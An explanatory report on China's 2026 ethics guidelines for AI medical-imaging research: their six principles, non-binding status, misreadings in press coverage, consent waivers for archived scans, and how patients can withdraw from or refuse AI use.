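# China's 2026 ethics guidelines for AI in medical imaging

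## What did China publish, and whom does it address?

The Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Medical Imaging Research are a ten-page Chinese government document about software that analyses medical scans (X-rays, CT, MRI, ultrasound and nuclear medicine scans, which show where a weakly radioactive tracer collects in the body). The Ministry of Science and Technology published the Chinese text, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, on its website on 27 August 2026. The medical ethics subcommittee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (the Subcommittee) wrote the guidelines for researchers, hospitals, companies and ethics committees. The guidelines explain how to handle patients' data, test a model and bring it into clinical use. They are guidance and contain no penalties, though they refer to other rules that are binding.

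### How imaging software works

A digital scan is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point, and a chest CT is a stack of hundreds of such grids. Developers begin with scans that doctors have labelled, for example by outlining a tumour or marking the scan as clear. A model, in most current products a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, turns each scan into a prediction, such as the probability that a patch of lung contains a nodule. The training program compares the prediction with the label, adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the whole collection many times. Developers then use a second set of scans, the validation data, to choose settings, and test the finished model on a third set, the test data, which they have kept out of the earlier steps. After that, the model can analyse unlabelled scans.

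The software may flag a suspicious spot, measure it, compare it with an earlier scan or rank patients by urgency. According to the review *AI Revolution in Radiology, Radiation Oncology and Nuclear Medicine*, developers built detection tools first, and these remain the most widely used in clinics. In China, the familiar examples are tools that detect lung nodules and rib fractures. A hospital vice-president told Guo Jinhui (2026), in *技术已至，支付渐近*, that software now reports the degree of narrowing in the heart's arteries at one touch, and that the reconstruction this requires used to take a long time.

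A team at the First Affiliated Hospital of Guangxi Medical University built an AI assistant for mammograms. According to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *新华智见丨让算法从赛场走向诊室* (2026), it marks suspicious areas, sorts the signs into points for the doctor's report, and warns insurance auditors of images that look spliced, duplicated or non-human. Huang and Peng's *AI赋能医保影像 推动“人工智能+健康”创新发展* (2026) also describes a screening use at the same hospital, in which doctors see the most suspicious cases first.

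### How many hospitals use it

The newest figures date from 5 November 2026. According to Guandian New Media's *94%医院使用AI产品 AI辅助诊断已纳入医保全国推广* (2026), 94% of Chinese hospitals use at least one AI product, and AI's "penetration" is above 50% in medical imaging, outpatient services and clinical decision support. Both figures are rough, because the 94% includes hospitals with only one product, and "penetration" could mean a share of hospitals, departments or scans. An older count confirms that imaging came first. By 2023, it accounted for 67% of the 59 AI products that China's regulator had approved as Class III medical devices, the highest-risk class, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*.

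Growing workloads help explain the demand for AI. Imaging data in China grow by 30% a year and the number of radiologists by 4.1%, according to a state television report in CNWest's *视频丨医保AI辅助诊断加速落地基层* (2026). If both rates held for five years, each radiologist would face about three times as much data. Some of the growth in data comes from thinner CT slices rather than more patients, but doctors still have to look through the slices.

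There is decent evidence that the software saves time, but the amount is uncertain because reported reading times without it range from 10 minutes to about half an hour. Wang Na of SenseTime, which sells such software, told Guo that a doctor needs about half an hour to read a thin-slice chest CT without AI and five to ten minutes with it. A doctor named Hou, in China Youth Daily's *AI takes on rising role in healthcare*, remembered needing more than 20 minutes before his department had the software. *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare* cites clinical trials in which reading time fell from 10 minutes to 30 seconds.

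### What is in the document

In *从原则倡导到精细指导，AI医学影像伦理治理迈出关键一步*, Liu Yin (2026) reported on the guidelines for Science and Technology Daily the day they were published. The state news agency Xinhua followed on 28 August, so some accounts give that later date. The guidelines themselves are dated only by month.

The guidelines have six numbered parts. Part 1 gives their purpose and scope. Part 2 defines ten terms: AI medical imaging, the data it uses, data masking, generalisation (how well a model does on new samples), the algorithmic black box, AI hallucination, explainability, specificity, sensitivity and precision. Part 3 sets out six principles. Part 4 has the general requirements, on obeying the law, informed consent, the division of responsibility and conflicts of interest. Part 5, the longest, has the special requirements, with four items each on data, algorithms and ethics review. Part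 6, on public communication, is two sentences long. Researchers are asked to take ethics training, describe their results accurately and explain their work to the public. The Subcommittee promises to assess the guidelines regularly and revise them when needed. A list of 18 reference documents follows, mostly Chinese laws and standards but also including the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health and a Singaporean guide to synthetic data.

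The six principles, in the order of the text:

1. Human well-being: researchers should put patients' health first and weigh the effects of a technology on life and health before they develop or apply it.
2. Fairness: they should correct discrimination and group bias in algorithms, keep the benefits open to everyone, and attend to children, older people and patients with rare diseases.
3. Respect for human agency: AI assists, a doctor makes the final decision, and patients can learn what the software does in their care and choose whether to accept it.
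4. Privacy and data security: those who hold scans should protect them from collection to destruction and give people a way to grant and withdraw authorisation.
5. Safety and control: researchers should manage risk over the whole life of a system, with prevention beforehand, control during use and a procedure for when something goes wrong.
6. Transparency and trustworthiness: developers should make a system's reasoning open to understanding and checking, and keep its history traceable from the first research to deployment.

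Zhang Jun, head of radiology at Huadong Hospital in Shanghai, told Liu that the document moves the ethics of this field from advocating principles to detailed guidance. That fairly describes much of part 5, where the Subcommittee asks for tests across different scanners, hospitals and populations. It fits less well where a number would help. For example, the Subcommittee says sensitivity and specificity should reach an "appropriate" standard but does not specify what that standard is.

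### Research, and a little of ordinary care

The word "research" in the title mostly excludes everyday hospital use. In part 1, the Subcommittee omits routine diagnosis from its list of subjects, which covers basic algorithm research, technical development, clinical validation and translation (转化), the step that carries a tested model into practice.

Several provisions still extend beyond research. The requirement to obey the law also covers product registration and clinical deployment. In part 5, the Subcommittee tells ethics committees to watch for performance drift, a change in how well a model works once it is in use, and for new problems after each update. The third principle gives "patients", a wider group than study participants, the right to know about the software and to accept or refuse it.

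On a plain reading of part 1, the guidelines do not address a county hospital that buys an approved lung-nodule product, runs it on every chest CT and collects nothing for study, because that hospital is not doing research. They do address the product's developer if it keeps studying and updating the model, because ethics committees should then follow what happens after release. The Subcommittee gave the hospital's patients a right, but wrote it into a principle for research, so it is unclear how far it protects someone who comes in for an ordinary scan. Many hospitals already use imaging software, so the guidelines leave a large area only partly covered.

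The Subcommittee wants duties clearly divided among the researchers, medical institutions, clinicians, technology companies and regulators covered by the guidelines. Wang Guoyu, a professor and member of the Subcommittee, told Liu that hospitals should build the ethical requirements into their management of both clinical research and the use of the technology. Wang said that developers carry the main responsibility for lawful data, validation and continuous monitoring, and that ethics committees need to get better at dealing with risks that change over time.

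### Where the press departs from the text

Most people outside the field will know the guidelines from Xinhua, either through its English report, *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026), or through its longer Chinese report, which appeared in Beijing Daily as *我国人工智能医学影像研究迎来首部专项伦理指引* (2026). Both list the six principles correctly, but they state some details less precisely than the ministry's text, in ways that change the meaning.

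Consent is the clearest case. Xinhua reported that participants may withdraw their authorisation "at any time", and the Chinese report uses the same phrase (随时). The Subcommittee wrote only that researchers should allow participants to withdraw consent and, elsewhere, that there should be a mechanism for withdrawing authorisation over data. Neither sentence mentions timing. The difference matters once a model has trained on a patient's scan, because the developer cannot simply remove that patient's images from the model.

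The Chinese report in Beijing Daily also omits a condition for the exemption from consent. According to the newspaper, researchers may use historical scans without consent after anonymisation and an ethics review. The Subcommittee also requires the data provider to have already signed a consent form. A hospital that relied on the newspaper could conclude that its whole archive was available.

The guidelines flatly prohibit (不得) deliberately using synthetic data, meaning images generated by an algorithm, to inflate a model's performance. For other kinds of overstatement, part 6 contains a milder request that researchers "avoid" one-sided exaggeration and false publicity. The English report describes a broader ban on exaggerating a model's performance by any means.

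Xinhua also narrows the text by attributing diagnostic bias to "imbalanced training samples", whereas the Subcommittee asks developers to look for bias in collection, labelling, training and evaluation. Xinhua's description would therefore miss bias caused by careless labelling of a perfectly balanced set of scans. Its English report gives the scope as algorithm development, trial verification and "clinical application", which includes the everyday use that part 1 leaves out. However, its statement that AI output shall not serve as a final diagnosis is a reasonable paraphrase of the third principle.

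### The push to use more of it

The guidelines came out during a government campaign to spread this software. On 4 November 2025, the National Health Commission and four other authorities published a plan for AI in health care. Its goals for 2027, as quoted in Huanqiu's *五部门联合发文促进和规范“人工智能+医疗卫生”应用发展*, include high-quality health datasets, specialised clinical models and wide use of AI assistance in medical institutions. For imaging, the plan encourages hospitals in the top two of China's three hospital grades to move from software for a single disease to software that finds several diseases in one organ.

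By 2030, those hospitals should "widely adopt" AI for imaging diagnosis and nearly all primary care should have AI assistance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). *Guidelines to Boost 'AI+' in Healthcare and Medical Services* (Lin, 2025) describes the technology as "fully embedded" by then, which is stronger than the official goal. Primary care is still short of that goal. In August 2026, decision support for general practitioners covered 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, according to CCTV News's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026).

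Funding is the campaign's weak point. The National Healthcare Security Administration, which runs public health insurance, also sets the prices of medical services. Guandian New Media reports that the insurer listed AI-assisted diagnosis as a chargeable item at the end of 2024 and extended it nationwide in April 2025. But Guo explains that the insurer lists AI as an "extension" of an existing service, with no separate charge. The patient pays the same for a CT with or without AI, and the hospital has to cover the software out of that price. Pathology received similar treatment in December 2025, according to IANS's *Ethical issues on data compliance loom as China's healthcare leans on AI*. Zhang Huimao, head of radiology at the First Hospital of Jilin University, told Guo that doctors have used lung-nodule software since about 2018 and that there is still no payment for it.

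The insurer has had more effect on the supply of scans. Under its November 2024 price rules for radiology, a public hospital must upload digital images so that patients can view them, other doctors can retrieve them and the insurer can check them. A hospital that cannot do so must charge five yuan less for the scan. Fu Chaoqi (2026), who works at the insurer's data centre, writes in *一张CT背后的“5元钱变革* that one purpose of the image cloud that stores these images is to support AI.

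In 2026 the insurer and the government of Guangxi, a region in southern China, used such data in a national imaging-AI competition. According to the insurer's *全国医保影像 AI 识图大赛公告（更新版）*, every team would get the same training data and a separate test set. The data came from 61 leading hospitals in Guangxi and comprised 85,800 cases with expert labels that the organisers checked against pathology results. Of 1,332 teams, 66 reached the final in Nanning in October, and the awards followed on 5 November. Legal Daily's *2026全国医保影像AI识图大赛颁奖大会在广西南宁举办* (2026) lists eight tracks: lung, kidney, breast and thyroid cancers; brain glioma; aneurysms in the skull; prostate lesions; and various diseases on chest X-rays. It also lists 23 first prizes, 43 second and 127 third. The first and second prizes add up to 66, so every finalist seems to have won one or the other.

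SenseTime won a first prize for lung cancer, and the People's Hospital of Beiliu, a small city in Guangxi, won three in different tracks. Legal Daily published no accuracy figures. The organisers matched the mix of cases to the diseases of Guangxi's population, so the prizes are weak evidence of how well the winners would do in another province.

That matters because the organisers want to move the best models into county hospitals through Guangxi's image cloud, which connected more than 1,780 medical institutions by late November, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph. This is translation as the Subcommittee uses the term, and the guidelines apply. Winning projects can receive up to 3 million yuan in research support, and a Guangxi insurance official told Huang and Peng that the region will consider prices for mature products and explore ways for insurance to pay for them.

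## Does anyone have to follow the guidelines?

No authority can punish anyone simply for ignoring the guidelines. The Subcommittee set no penalty or effective date and named no body to enforce them. Its only commitment for the future is to review and revise the text regularly. The guidelines still matter in practice because many of their duties also exist in binding law, and ethics committees can use the guidelines when deciding whether a study may start.

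The guidelines sound more binding than they are. Most provisions use "should" (应), but the Subcommittee used "must not" (不得) three times. Researchers must not use imaging research for illegal or harmful ends, pass off synthetic data as real patients' data, or use synthetic data to inflate a model's performance or avoid ethics review. Xinhua's English report uses "require" and "prohibit" throughout, so a foreign reader could easily take it for news of a regulation. The last paragraph of Xinhua's Chinese report describes the guidelines more accurately, as a code of conduct that researchers, hospitals and companies can refer to (可参照).

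The Subcommittee could not have attached a fine to the guidelines. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create a penalty, and a committee's guidelines are none of these.

### How the ministry issued earlier guidelines

The ministry published the text under the heading "attachment" (附件), so a covering notice probably went with it, but neither Xinhua nor Liu quotes one. The nearest substitute is the ministry's notice of 2 February 2024, which offered two earlier sets of guidelines to research institutions and researchers "for reference" (参考使用). One set covered brain-computer interfaces, devices that read brain signals to control a machine, and the other covered chimeras that combine human and animal cells.

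Chinese ministries issue documents differently when they expect compliance. In September 2023, the science ministry and nine other bodies issued the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review with the instruction "please comply" (请遵照实施), addressed them to every province, and gave them an official document number.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, also calls the 2024 text's principles "non-binding" in the introduction to its English translation, *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024). According to CSET, the national ethics committee answers to a commission of the Chinese Communist Party. The ministry publishes the committee's work, but the committee is not a regulator.

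Guidelines on human genome editing joined the series in 2024, and the committee's life sciences subcommittee completed guidelines on human genetic data in May 2026. The brain-computer, genetic data and imaging guidelines share a six-part structure, from purpose and terms to public communication, and end with the same promise of review and revision. None of the three contains a penalty. For firmer requirements, the genetic data guidelines refer to other law. For example, anyone who suffers a data leak is told to report it to the authorities "in accordance with relevant national provisions".

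The texts differ, though. The brain-computer guidelines let participants withdraw unconditionally and at any stage, but the Subcommittee left both assurances out of the imaging text.

### How guidance can become an obligation

The guidelines take effect mainly through ethics committees. Under the 2023 medical review measures, a hospital may not start research on people or their data until a committee has approved it, though some studies are exempt. The committee has to judge whether an AI study is good enough, and part 5 of the guidelines lists what to look at. If a team has tested its model on scans from only one machine, a committee that uses the list can ask for tests on other machines before it approves the next stage. The team can't object that the guidelines aren't binding, because the committee's power to refuse approval comes from the measures.

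The same measures also affect companies, because they require a hospital that gives a company patient data to review the project and specify in a contract how the company may use the data. A developer without its own ethics committee will therefore face the expectations of the hospital's committee when it asks for scans.

Ethics committees needed help reviewing medical AI research. *医学人工智能研究伦理审查实施路径探析* (2025) describes an attempt to develop a review procedure from Chinese and foreign rules and everyday practice. Its recommendations include setting separate review points for different types of study and involving software engineers and computer scientists in the review. The guidelines save other hospitals some of the work of developing their own procedures.

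The guidelines do not give ethics committees the expertise they need. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang Fan (*AI与伦理*, 2026) that the ability of these committees varies widely between institutions. Liu wants every committee to include people who know the technology under review, or at least to hire an independent adviser. A committee without one can confirm that a validation report exists, but will struggle to judge whether the validation was any good.

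The other route is for a local government or institution to write a non-binding text into its own rules. The best evidence concerns an older document, the New Generation AI Ethics Norms (2021), which a national expert committee on AI governance published as "ethical guidance" and which the Subcommittee lists among its references. In December 2024, Chongqing's science bureau named the norms as one of the bases for its operating guide to ethics review (2024) and told local departments to comply with the guide. The bureau also adopted some of the norms' content by extending ethics review to the management, development, supply and use of AI, the four activities the norms cover.

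A Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China also cites the 2021 norms in its ethics committee's charter (2026) and requires staff to apply for review before they begin projects that raise questions of AI ethics. Shenzhen's health commission used the norms only as background in its explanation of indicators for judging medical AI governance.

There is less evidence of uptake for the series that includes the imaging guidelines. Sun Yat-sen University reposted the 2024 notice on its research website, which shows only that the notice circulated. The ministry sent a guide to responsible research to provincial science departments, again for "reference", with its *关于发布《负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）》的通知* (2023). Shanghai's science commission put that guide online, which also shows only circulation.

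Provinces can act on a "reference" text when they have a reason to. The national health ministry's *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引* (2024) lists possible uses of AI in health care, starting with imaging diagnosis. The Xinjiang health commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）* is meant to put those uses and the national plan of November 2025 into practice. Its goals for 2028 include large-scale use of AI image analysis. But a list of uses brings a province new services and projects, while the imaging guidelines mostly bring extra tests and paperwork, so Xinjiang's example is weak evidence that provinces will take up the guidelines as readily.

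### Which duties bind through other law

Four sets of rules apply to much of what the guidelines address. The Personal Information Protection Law governs the scans as personal data, and the 2023 medical review measures govern research. The device regulations control which products may reach patients, and the health ministry's rules control how doctors and hospitals provide care.

| Rules | Main duty for imaging software | Who enforces it |
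|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Treat health data as sensitive: have a specific purpose and real need, protect the data strictly, and assess the risks beforehand | The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates; health and other departments act in their own fields |
| 2023 medical review measures | Obtain ethics approval before research begins, and accept follow-up review | Health departments for hospitals; education departments for universities |
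| Regulations on the Supervision and Administration of Medical Devices | Register a Class II or III product before it goes on sale | The national drug and device regulator for Class III; provincial regulators for Class II |
| Health ministry's online care rules (2022) | Do not let AI software take the doctor's place | Health departments |

For a serious breach of the Personal Information Protection Law, the authorities can fine an organisation up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover in the previous year. A hospital that gives identifiable scans to a developer without a legal basis risks such a fine regardless of the guidelines.

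Device registration has the most influence on which products reach patients. China sorts devices into three classes by risk, according to a company's draft Hong Kong prospectus (2026). Makers of low-risk Class I devices only file documents with the city authorities. Provincial regulators examine and register domestic Class II devices, and the National Medical Products Administration does the same for Class III. Under the national regulator's 2021 classification principles, software with a new and still unproven algorithm falls into Class III if it helps the doctor decide, for instance by pointing out a suspected tumour, and into Class II if it only processes or measures images for the doctor's reference.

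To register such software, a company normally has to submit a clinical evaluation. It can run a clinical trial or analyse published studies and clinical data on an equivalent product already in use. If it sells an unregistered Class II or III device and the goods are worth at least 10,000 yuan, the fine is 15 to 30 times their value.

The regulator's 2022 guidance on reviewing AI devices is not compulsory, but applicants have good reason to follow it because the reviewers who assess their applications use it. The imaging guidelines could carry similar weight, but only if ethics committees take them as seriously as device reviewers take the 2022 guidance.

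Registration also doesn't apply to a university team that builds a model, publishes a paper and never offers the software for clinical use. The Subcommittee asks for tests to be repeated on another hospital's scanners, but none of the four sets of rules in the table requires such a team to do this. The main way to get the team to follow the guidelines is through the ethics committee, which can now also use the 2026 AI review measures.

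The health ministry's 2022 rules apply to online consultations, a narrower scope than the table may suggest. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically in those consultations. They were not written for radiologists reading CT scans with AI markings, but the general law on doctors still requires radiologists to examine each case personally before signing a report.

In June 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released a draft security guide for AI in health care for public comment. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), doctors would have to review and confirm every AI diagnosis or treatment plan. Hospitals should tell patients how far AI is involved in their care, and patients could refuse it. The Subcommittee's third principle includes similar rights, but its document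 is about research. The TC260 draft covers ordinary care, so it would apply to a county hospital that simply buys an AI lung-nodule product.

TC260 took comments on the draft until 24 June 2026. Even in final form, it would be one of the committee's "practice guides", which advise on meeting laws and standards but do not bind anyone by themselves. A patient who wanted to refuse AI could then cite two official texts, but neither would be backed by a penalty.

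### From principles to detailed guidance?

Zhang Jun said that the guidelines move from advocating principles to detailed guidance. In June 2026, Cong Bin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said almost the same thing about the genetic data guidelines, calling them a crucial step from "principled advocacy" toward "refined guidance". *Ethical Guidelines to Regulate Human Genetic Data Research* (Xu, Liu and Li, 2026) quoted him in Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's own newspaper. Zhang's remark appeared in the same newspaper eleven weeks later, and Liu Yin worked on both articles. The phrase looks like a stock formula, so it carries little weight as an expert's independent finding. It could still be true, and can be checked against the provisions.

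By a rough count, twelve of the sixteen items in Parts 4 and 5 of the guidelines are specific enough for a committee to check. The committee can ask to see the written consent forms, the declarations of interest, the data provider's authorisation and the research records. It can check that the data agreement covers what the Subcommittee lists, including purpose, access control, encrypted storage and backup. It can also check that the team has a common standard for labelling, has masked the data it shares and has marked synthetic images as synthetic. It can ask for the algorithm's results on data from other scanners, hospitals and populations, a numerical measure of bias, external validation and a plan to detect performance drift.

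The other four items are too general to check in this way. One is that researchers should obey the law and "internationally recognised" ethical norms, which it doesn't name. Another calls for a clear division of responsibility without specifying who is responsible for what. The third is that performance should reach an "appropriate" standard and explanations should be good enough for doctors and regulators to trust the output. The last is about whether the research has scientific and social value, which ethics committees already consider for every study. The six principles in part 3 are even more general.

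Even the twelve checkable items contain no numbers. Testing a model at two hospitals counts as testing across institutions, as does testing it at twenty. The Subcommittee asks for a measure of bias but does not say which measure to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the work was done but must judge whether it is sufficient, and the committees that most need guidance are the least able to make that judgement.

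The guidelines reasonably leave out some numbers, because a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain and one that measures bone age need different levels of accuracy, and any fixed figure would soon be out of date. These reasons don't explain the vagueness about procedure, where more detail is clearly possible. Beijing's 2023 draft inspection guide for makers of AI devices, for example, bars the people who label images from also reviewing the labels or settling disagreements about them. It also requires companies to define the qualifications and experience these people need and keep records of their training and tests. The Subcommittee asks only for a uniform standard on labellers' qualifications and methods.

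The 2024 brain-computer guidelines were also more exact in places. They specify the reports that researchers should provide for implants, including biocompatibility tests and studies of safety and efficacy in large animals. The imaging guidelines cover a wide range of topics, and Zhang is right that a radiology researcher learns far more from them than from a list of principles. But they give less detail about how to do the work. Wang Guoyu of the Subcommittee seems to accept this, and told Liu that several parties still need to work together to turn the ethical norms into practical working rules.

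### Uptake since August 2026

By early September 2026, there were no reports of a hospital, university or province adopting the guidelines. Public discussion consisted of summaries and approving comments, with no published criticism. The experts in Liu's article all welcomed the guidelines. Qu Jingjing of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, for example, said they showed China's firm position on the ethics of medical AI.

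A few weeks is too soon to expect much. Chongqing's guide came more than three years after the 2021 norms it draws on, and the Suzhou charter came more than four years after them. A hospital can also start using the guidelines without announcing it, by adding a question about scanners or synthetic images to the form researchers use to apply for ethics approval.

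## When must patients be asked for consent?

Under section 4.2 of the guidelines, researchers need a patient's written consent before they study the patient's scans, with one exception for stored scans. The Subcommittee wants an ethics committee to approve both the consent form and the way researchers obtain the signature. The Subcommittee also asks for a right to withdraw and, where necessary, "dynamic" consent. Researchers can reuse stored scans without asking again only if the patients had already signed a consent form, the scans are anonymised, and an ethics committee confirms that the study meets the 2023 medical review measures.

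Most of the guidelines' consent requirements were already compulsory. Under the 2023 medical review measures, researchers must obtain a signed form before a study begins, or recorded oral consent from anyone who cannot consent in writing. The form must cover the study's purpose and risks, how the researchers will use the data, and whether they will share or reuse it. Researchers must go through the form point by point with the person and allow enough time to decide. For a child, a guardian signs, and the researchers also explain the study to the child as far as possible and ask for the child's agreement.

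A hospital researcher who breaks the consent rules risks an official warning. The law firm Han Kun (2023) explained in *伦理审查新规重点快评* that the health ministry kept its 2016 measures on the ethical review of biomedical research in force alongside the new ones, and that health departments use the older measures to deal with violations by hospitals. The ministry's September 2024 rules on clinical research cite both sets of measures as their basis, and the Subcommittee lists both among its references. The two sets differ on when researchers may go without consent.

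### Dynamic consent

The Subcommittee doesn't define dynamic consent. The term usually means that participants keep making decisions about their data after they first sign a consent form. A participant registers on a website or app and sets preferences, for example allowing university studies but not company ones. When researchers want to use the data in a new study, the participant receives a message and can accept, refuse or change an earlier choice. The system records each decision, and the data manager has to check it before releasing a scan.

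The main alternative is broad consent, in which patients agree once to a range of future research. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *New requirements and key points for review for research related to health information data*, describe this as trusting the institution's management instead of keeping personal control. In their example of how it can fail, members of the Havasupai tribe gave broad consent in 1990 when they donated blood to Arizona State University researchers for a diabetes study. The researchers later used the leftover blood to study mental illness and the tribe's geographic origins, and members denied agreeing to that. A message before each new study would have given them a chance to refuse. Chen and colleagues think dynamic consent works better in theory, but point out that it would require institutions to classify their data much more finely.

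The guidelines also don't specify when dynamic consent is "necessary". The best indication is in the 2023 medical review measures, which require fresh consent if the content of the research changes substantially, the risk rises, or a participant gains legal capacity, for example by reaching adulthood. A team that collected chest CTs to find lung nodules and now wants to use them to predict heart disease would probably have to ask the patients again. Dynamic consent makes this easier, though a paper form is enough for a single study with a fixed purpose. Dynamic consent also requires a lasting link between each patient and each scan, so it cannot work with anonymised scans.

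### The waiver for stored scans

For the waiver, the Subcommittee refers ethics committees to the "relevant requirements" of the 2023 medical review measures, but no article in the measures waives consent. The closest is a rule for psychology, which lets researchers ask for consent afterwards if asking first would distort people's answers.

The Subcommittee probably had Article 32 in mind, which exempts some studies from ethics review. Research on anonymised data qualifies if it harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. Article 32 does not quite fit, because a study exempt from review would not normally go before the committee that is supposed to confirm the waiver. Han Kun noted in 2023 that it was unclear who decides whether a study is exempt. Shenzhen's 2024 local standard for ethics review has since settled this for the city's hospitals. Researchers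 apply for the exemption and the committee's chair confirms it. An exemption from review does not remove the need for consent, so the article requiring a signed form still applies.

The 2016 measures allow a waiver, though strictly it removes only the need for a signed form. It applies either when the patient cannot be found or when donors have signed a consent. In their national guide for ethics committees (2023), the health ministry's ethics experts and the Chinese Hospital Association put both grounds into one list of conditions, which they call "necessary and sufficient". Read literally, the guide allows a waiver only when both grounds are met.

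| Rules | Must the patient have signed before? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines (2026) | Yes | Scans are anonymised; committee confirms that the 2023 measures are met |
| 2016 measures, first ground | No | Data are identifiable but the patient cannot be found; no personal privacy or commercial interests involved |
| 2016 measures, second ground | Yes, for all medical research | Applies to donors of biological samples and related information |
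| National guide (2023) | Yes, if read literally | Both 2016 grounds together; minimal risk; no harm to patients' rights |
| Shenzhen standard (2024) | No | Minimal risk; study impossible without a waiver; no further contact with patients; no personal privacy or commercial interests involved |

The Subcommittee seems to have combined the second ground for waiving consent in the 2016 rules with the anonymisation in Article 32. Its waiver is narrower overall than the other rules because it requires both an earlier signed consent form and anonymised scans. It is wider than that 2016 ground, however, because it covers scans as well as samples and does not require the earlier form to have allowed "all medical research".

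The waiver's effect on companies is unclear. If the "relevant requirements" include Article 32's limit on commercial interests, a company cannot use the waiver to train a product it intends to sell. The same article excludes sensitive personal information, which normally includes medical data. A committee that applied this exclusion to the original scans would reject every application, making the waiver useless. It makes more sense to apply the exclusion to the anonymised data, which contains no personal information if the anonymisation worked.

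Hospitals are likely to interpret these consent rules in different ways. The 2016 measures set out their waiver in a single article, but Shenzhen wrote in its explanation of the local standard that institutions had understood the measures differently.

### New scans and old archives

When a hospital recruits patients for a trial and takes new chest CTs, every patient has to sign a consent form, because the waiver covers only retrospective data. The form should mention any sharing with a company and any later reuse. If doctors will see the software's results during the trial, patients also need to be told what the software does in their care. The guidelines leave open whether a patient who agrees to the training of one model has also agreed to the use of the same scans for the developer's later models. The rule on substantial changes suggests asking again if the purpose is new, but it is unclear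 whether an improved version of the same nodule detector counts as a substantial change.

The waiver fits best when a hospital has, for example, ten years of archived chest CTs from patients who signed a general research consent when they came in. The hospital should first match the consent forms to the scans and remove the scans of anyone who didn't sign, because nobody can tell who signed once the scans are anonymised. It then anonymises the rest and applies to its committee.

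The Subcommittee requires "a consent form" from earlier but doesn't specify what the patient must have agreed to. A form from 2016 that mentions "teaching and research" may have given patients no reason to expect a company to train software on their scans. For data from earlier research, Shenzhen's standard sensibly requires the new study to meet the conditions of the original consent, a test that committees elsewhere could adopt. When the old form clearly covers the new study, the waiver mainly saves the hospital from asking a second time. Otherwise, the committee has to decide, without help from the guidelines, whether a signature given for something else is enough.

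If the same patients signed nothing, the hospital cannot use the guidelines' waiver, however well it anonymises the scans. It would have to contact ten years of patients, some of whom have moved or died. It also can't put up a notice and treat silence as agreement. Chen and colleagues write that Chinese rules are based on people opting in, and that opting out is new to China and needs more research and testing.

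Other rules might still allow the study. The first ground in the 2016 measures covers patients who cannot be found, but a hospital with working phone numbers for most of them would struggle to use it. A committee in Shenzhen could approve a non-commercial study under the local standard, which requires no earlier signature. The hospital could also anonymise the scans and apply for an exemption under Article 32, but it would have to process identifiable scans to do so, and that step might itself need consent. Chen Chih-hsiung, a law dean in Taiwan, raised this problem in a lecture summarised in National Taiwan University Hospital's ethics quarterly (2024). He said that ethics applications in Taiwan often draw on foreign data law, including the argument that even breaking the link between data and a person needs that person's consent.

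The Subcommittee did not explain what an ethics committee should do when the guidelines rule out a waiver that other rules allow. The guidelines are not binding, so they cannot remove a waiver in the 2016 measures. A cautious committee may still refuse one, which would be a loss for research because hospitals collected most old scans for treatment, not for studies. In *医疗人工智能领域同意规则的困境与出路*, Yang and Deng (2025) argue for keeping consent but varying what it requires by setting and purpose. A similar approach would suit old archives better than requiring signatures that hospitals did not seek when they took the scans.

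### Withdrawing after the scan has been used

The guidelines don't specify when people may withdraw, but the 2023 medical review measures allow them to leave a study at any stage, unconditionally and without giving a reason. Xinhua's "at any time" therefore correctly describes the rules for research. However, the measures don't require researchers to delete data they have already collected.

Anonymisation makes the right to withdraw harder to use. Before researchers share scans with a technical team or another outside party, the Subcommittee wants them processed so that nobody can identify the patient or reverse the process. This may not be possible for medical scans, but if it works, a patient who later asks to withdraw cannot be helped, because nobody can tell which scans are theirs. A hospital could keep a list linking patients to code numbers, but then the scans are not anonymised and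 the consent waiver no longer applies. Patients whose scans are used under the waiver therefore have the protection of anonymity but cannot in practice withdraw.

Hospitals should tell patients about the deadline for withdrawing. Ethics committees already have to check that participants know the effects of leaving a study, so a committee can require a sentence saying that patients can withdraw their scans until a given date, when the hospital will anonymise them. The hospital can also keep its own identifiable copy for care and leave the patient out of any later release.

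Training creates a further problem even if the scan is still traceable, because its effect is spread across the model's numbers and there is no single part to delete. The developer can do several things when a patient withdraws:

- Delete the stored scan and its labels, and leave the present model as it is.
- Leave the scan out when training the next version.
- Train the present model again from the beginning without the scan, which is thorough but can be expensive.
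- Adjust the model to reduce the scan's influence, which is cheaper but hard to verify.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed when a patient withdraws by dividing the scans into groups from the start, training a separate model on each group and combining the predictions. They then retrain only the model for that patient's group. Splitting the scans often lowers accuracy somewhat, because each model learns from fewer of them.

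The guidelines don't specify which of these a patient can expect. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent does not invalidate what an organisation did with the data beforehand, but the organisation should then delete the data. If deletion is technically difficult, it must stop using the data except to store and protect them. The first two steps on the list fit that rule well. It is less clear whether continuing to run the trained model counts as using the patient's data. Removing one scan from a large collection would barely change the model, so full retraining for each withdrawal seems excessive, unless the model can reproduce the scan or reveal whose it was. Either way, the consent form should state what the developer will do.

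### Telling patients about AI, and letting them refuse

Consent to research covers the use of a patient's data. The third principle gives patients the right to know about the software used in their own care, including its risks and limitations, and to refuse it. A patient may be happy to donate old scans to a study but want only a doctor to read a new one, or may accept the software but not want to donate scans.

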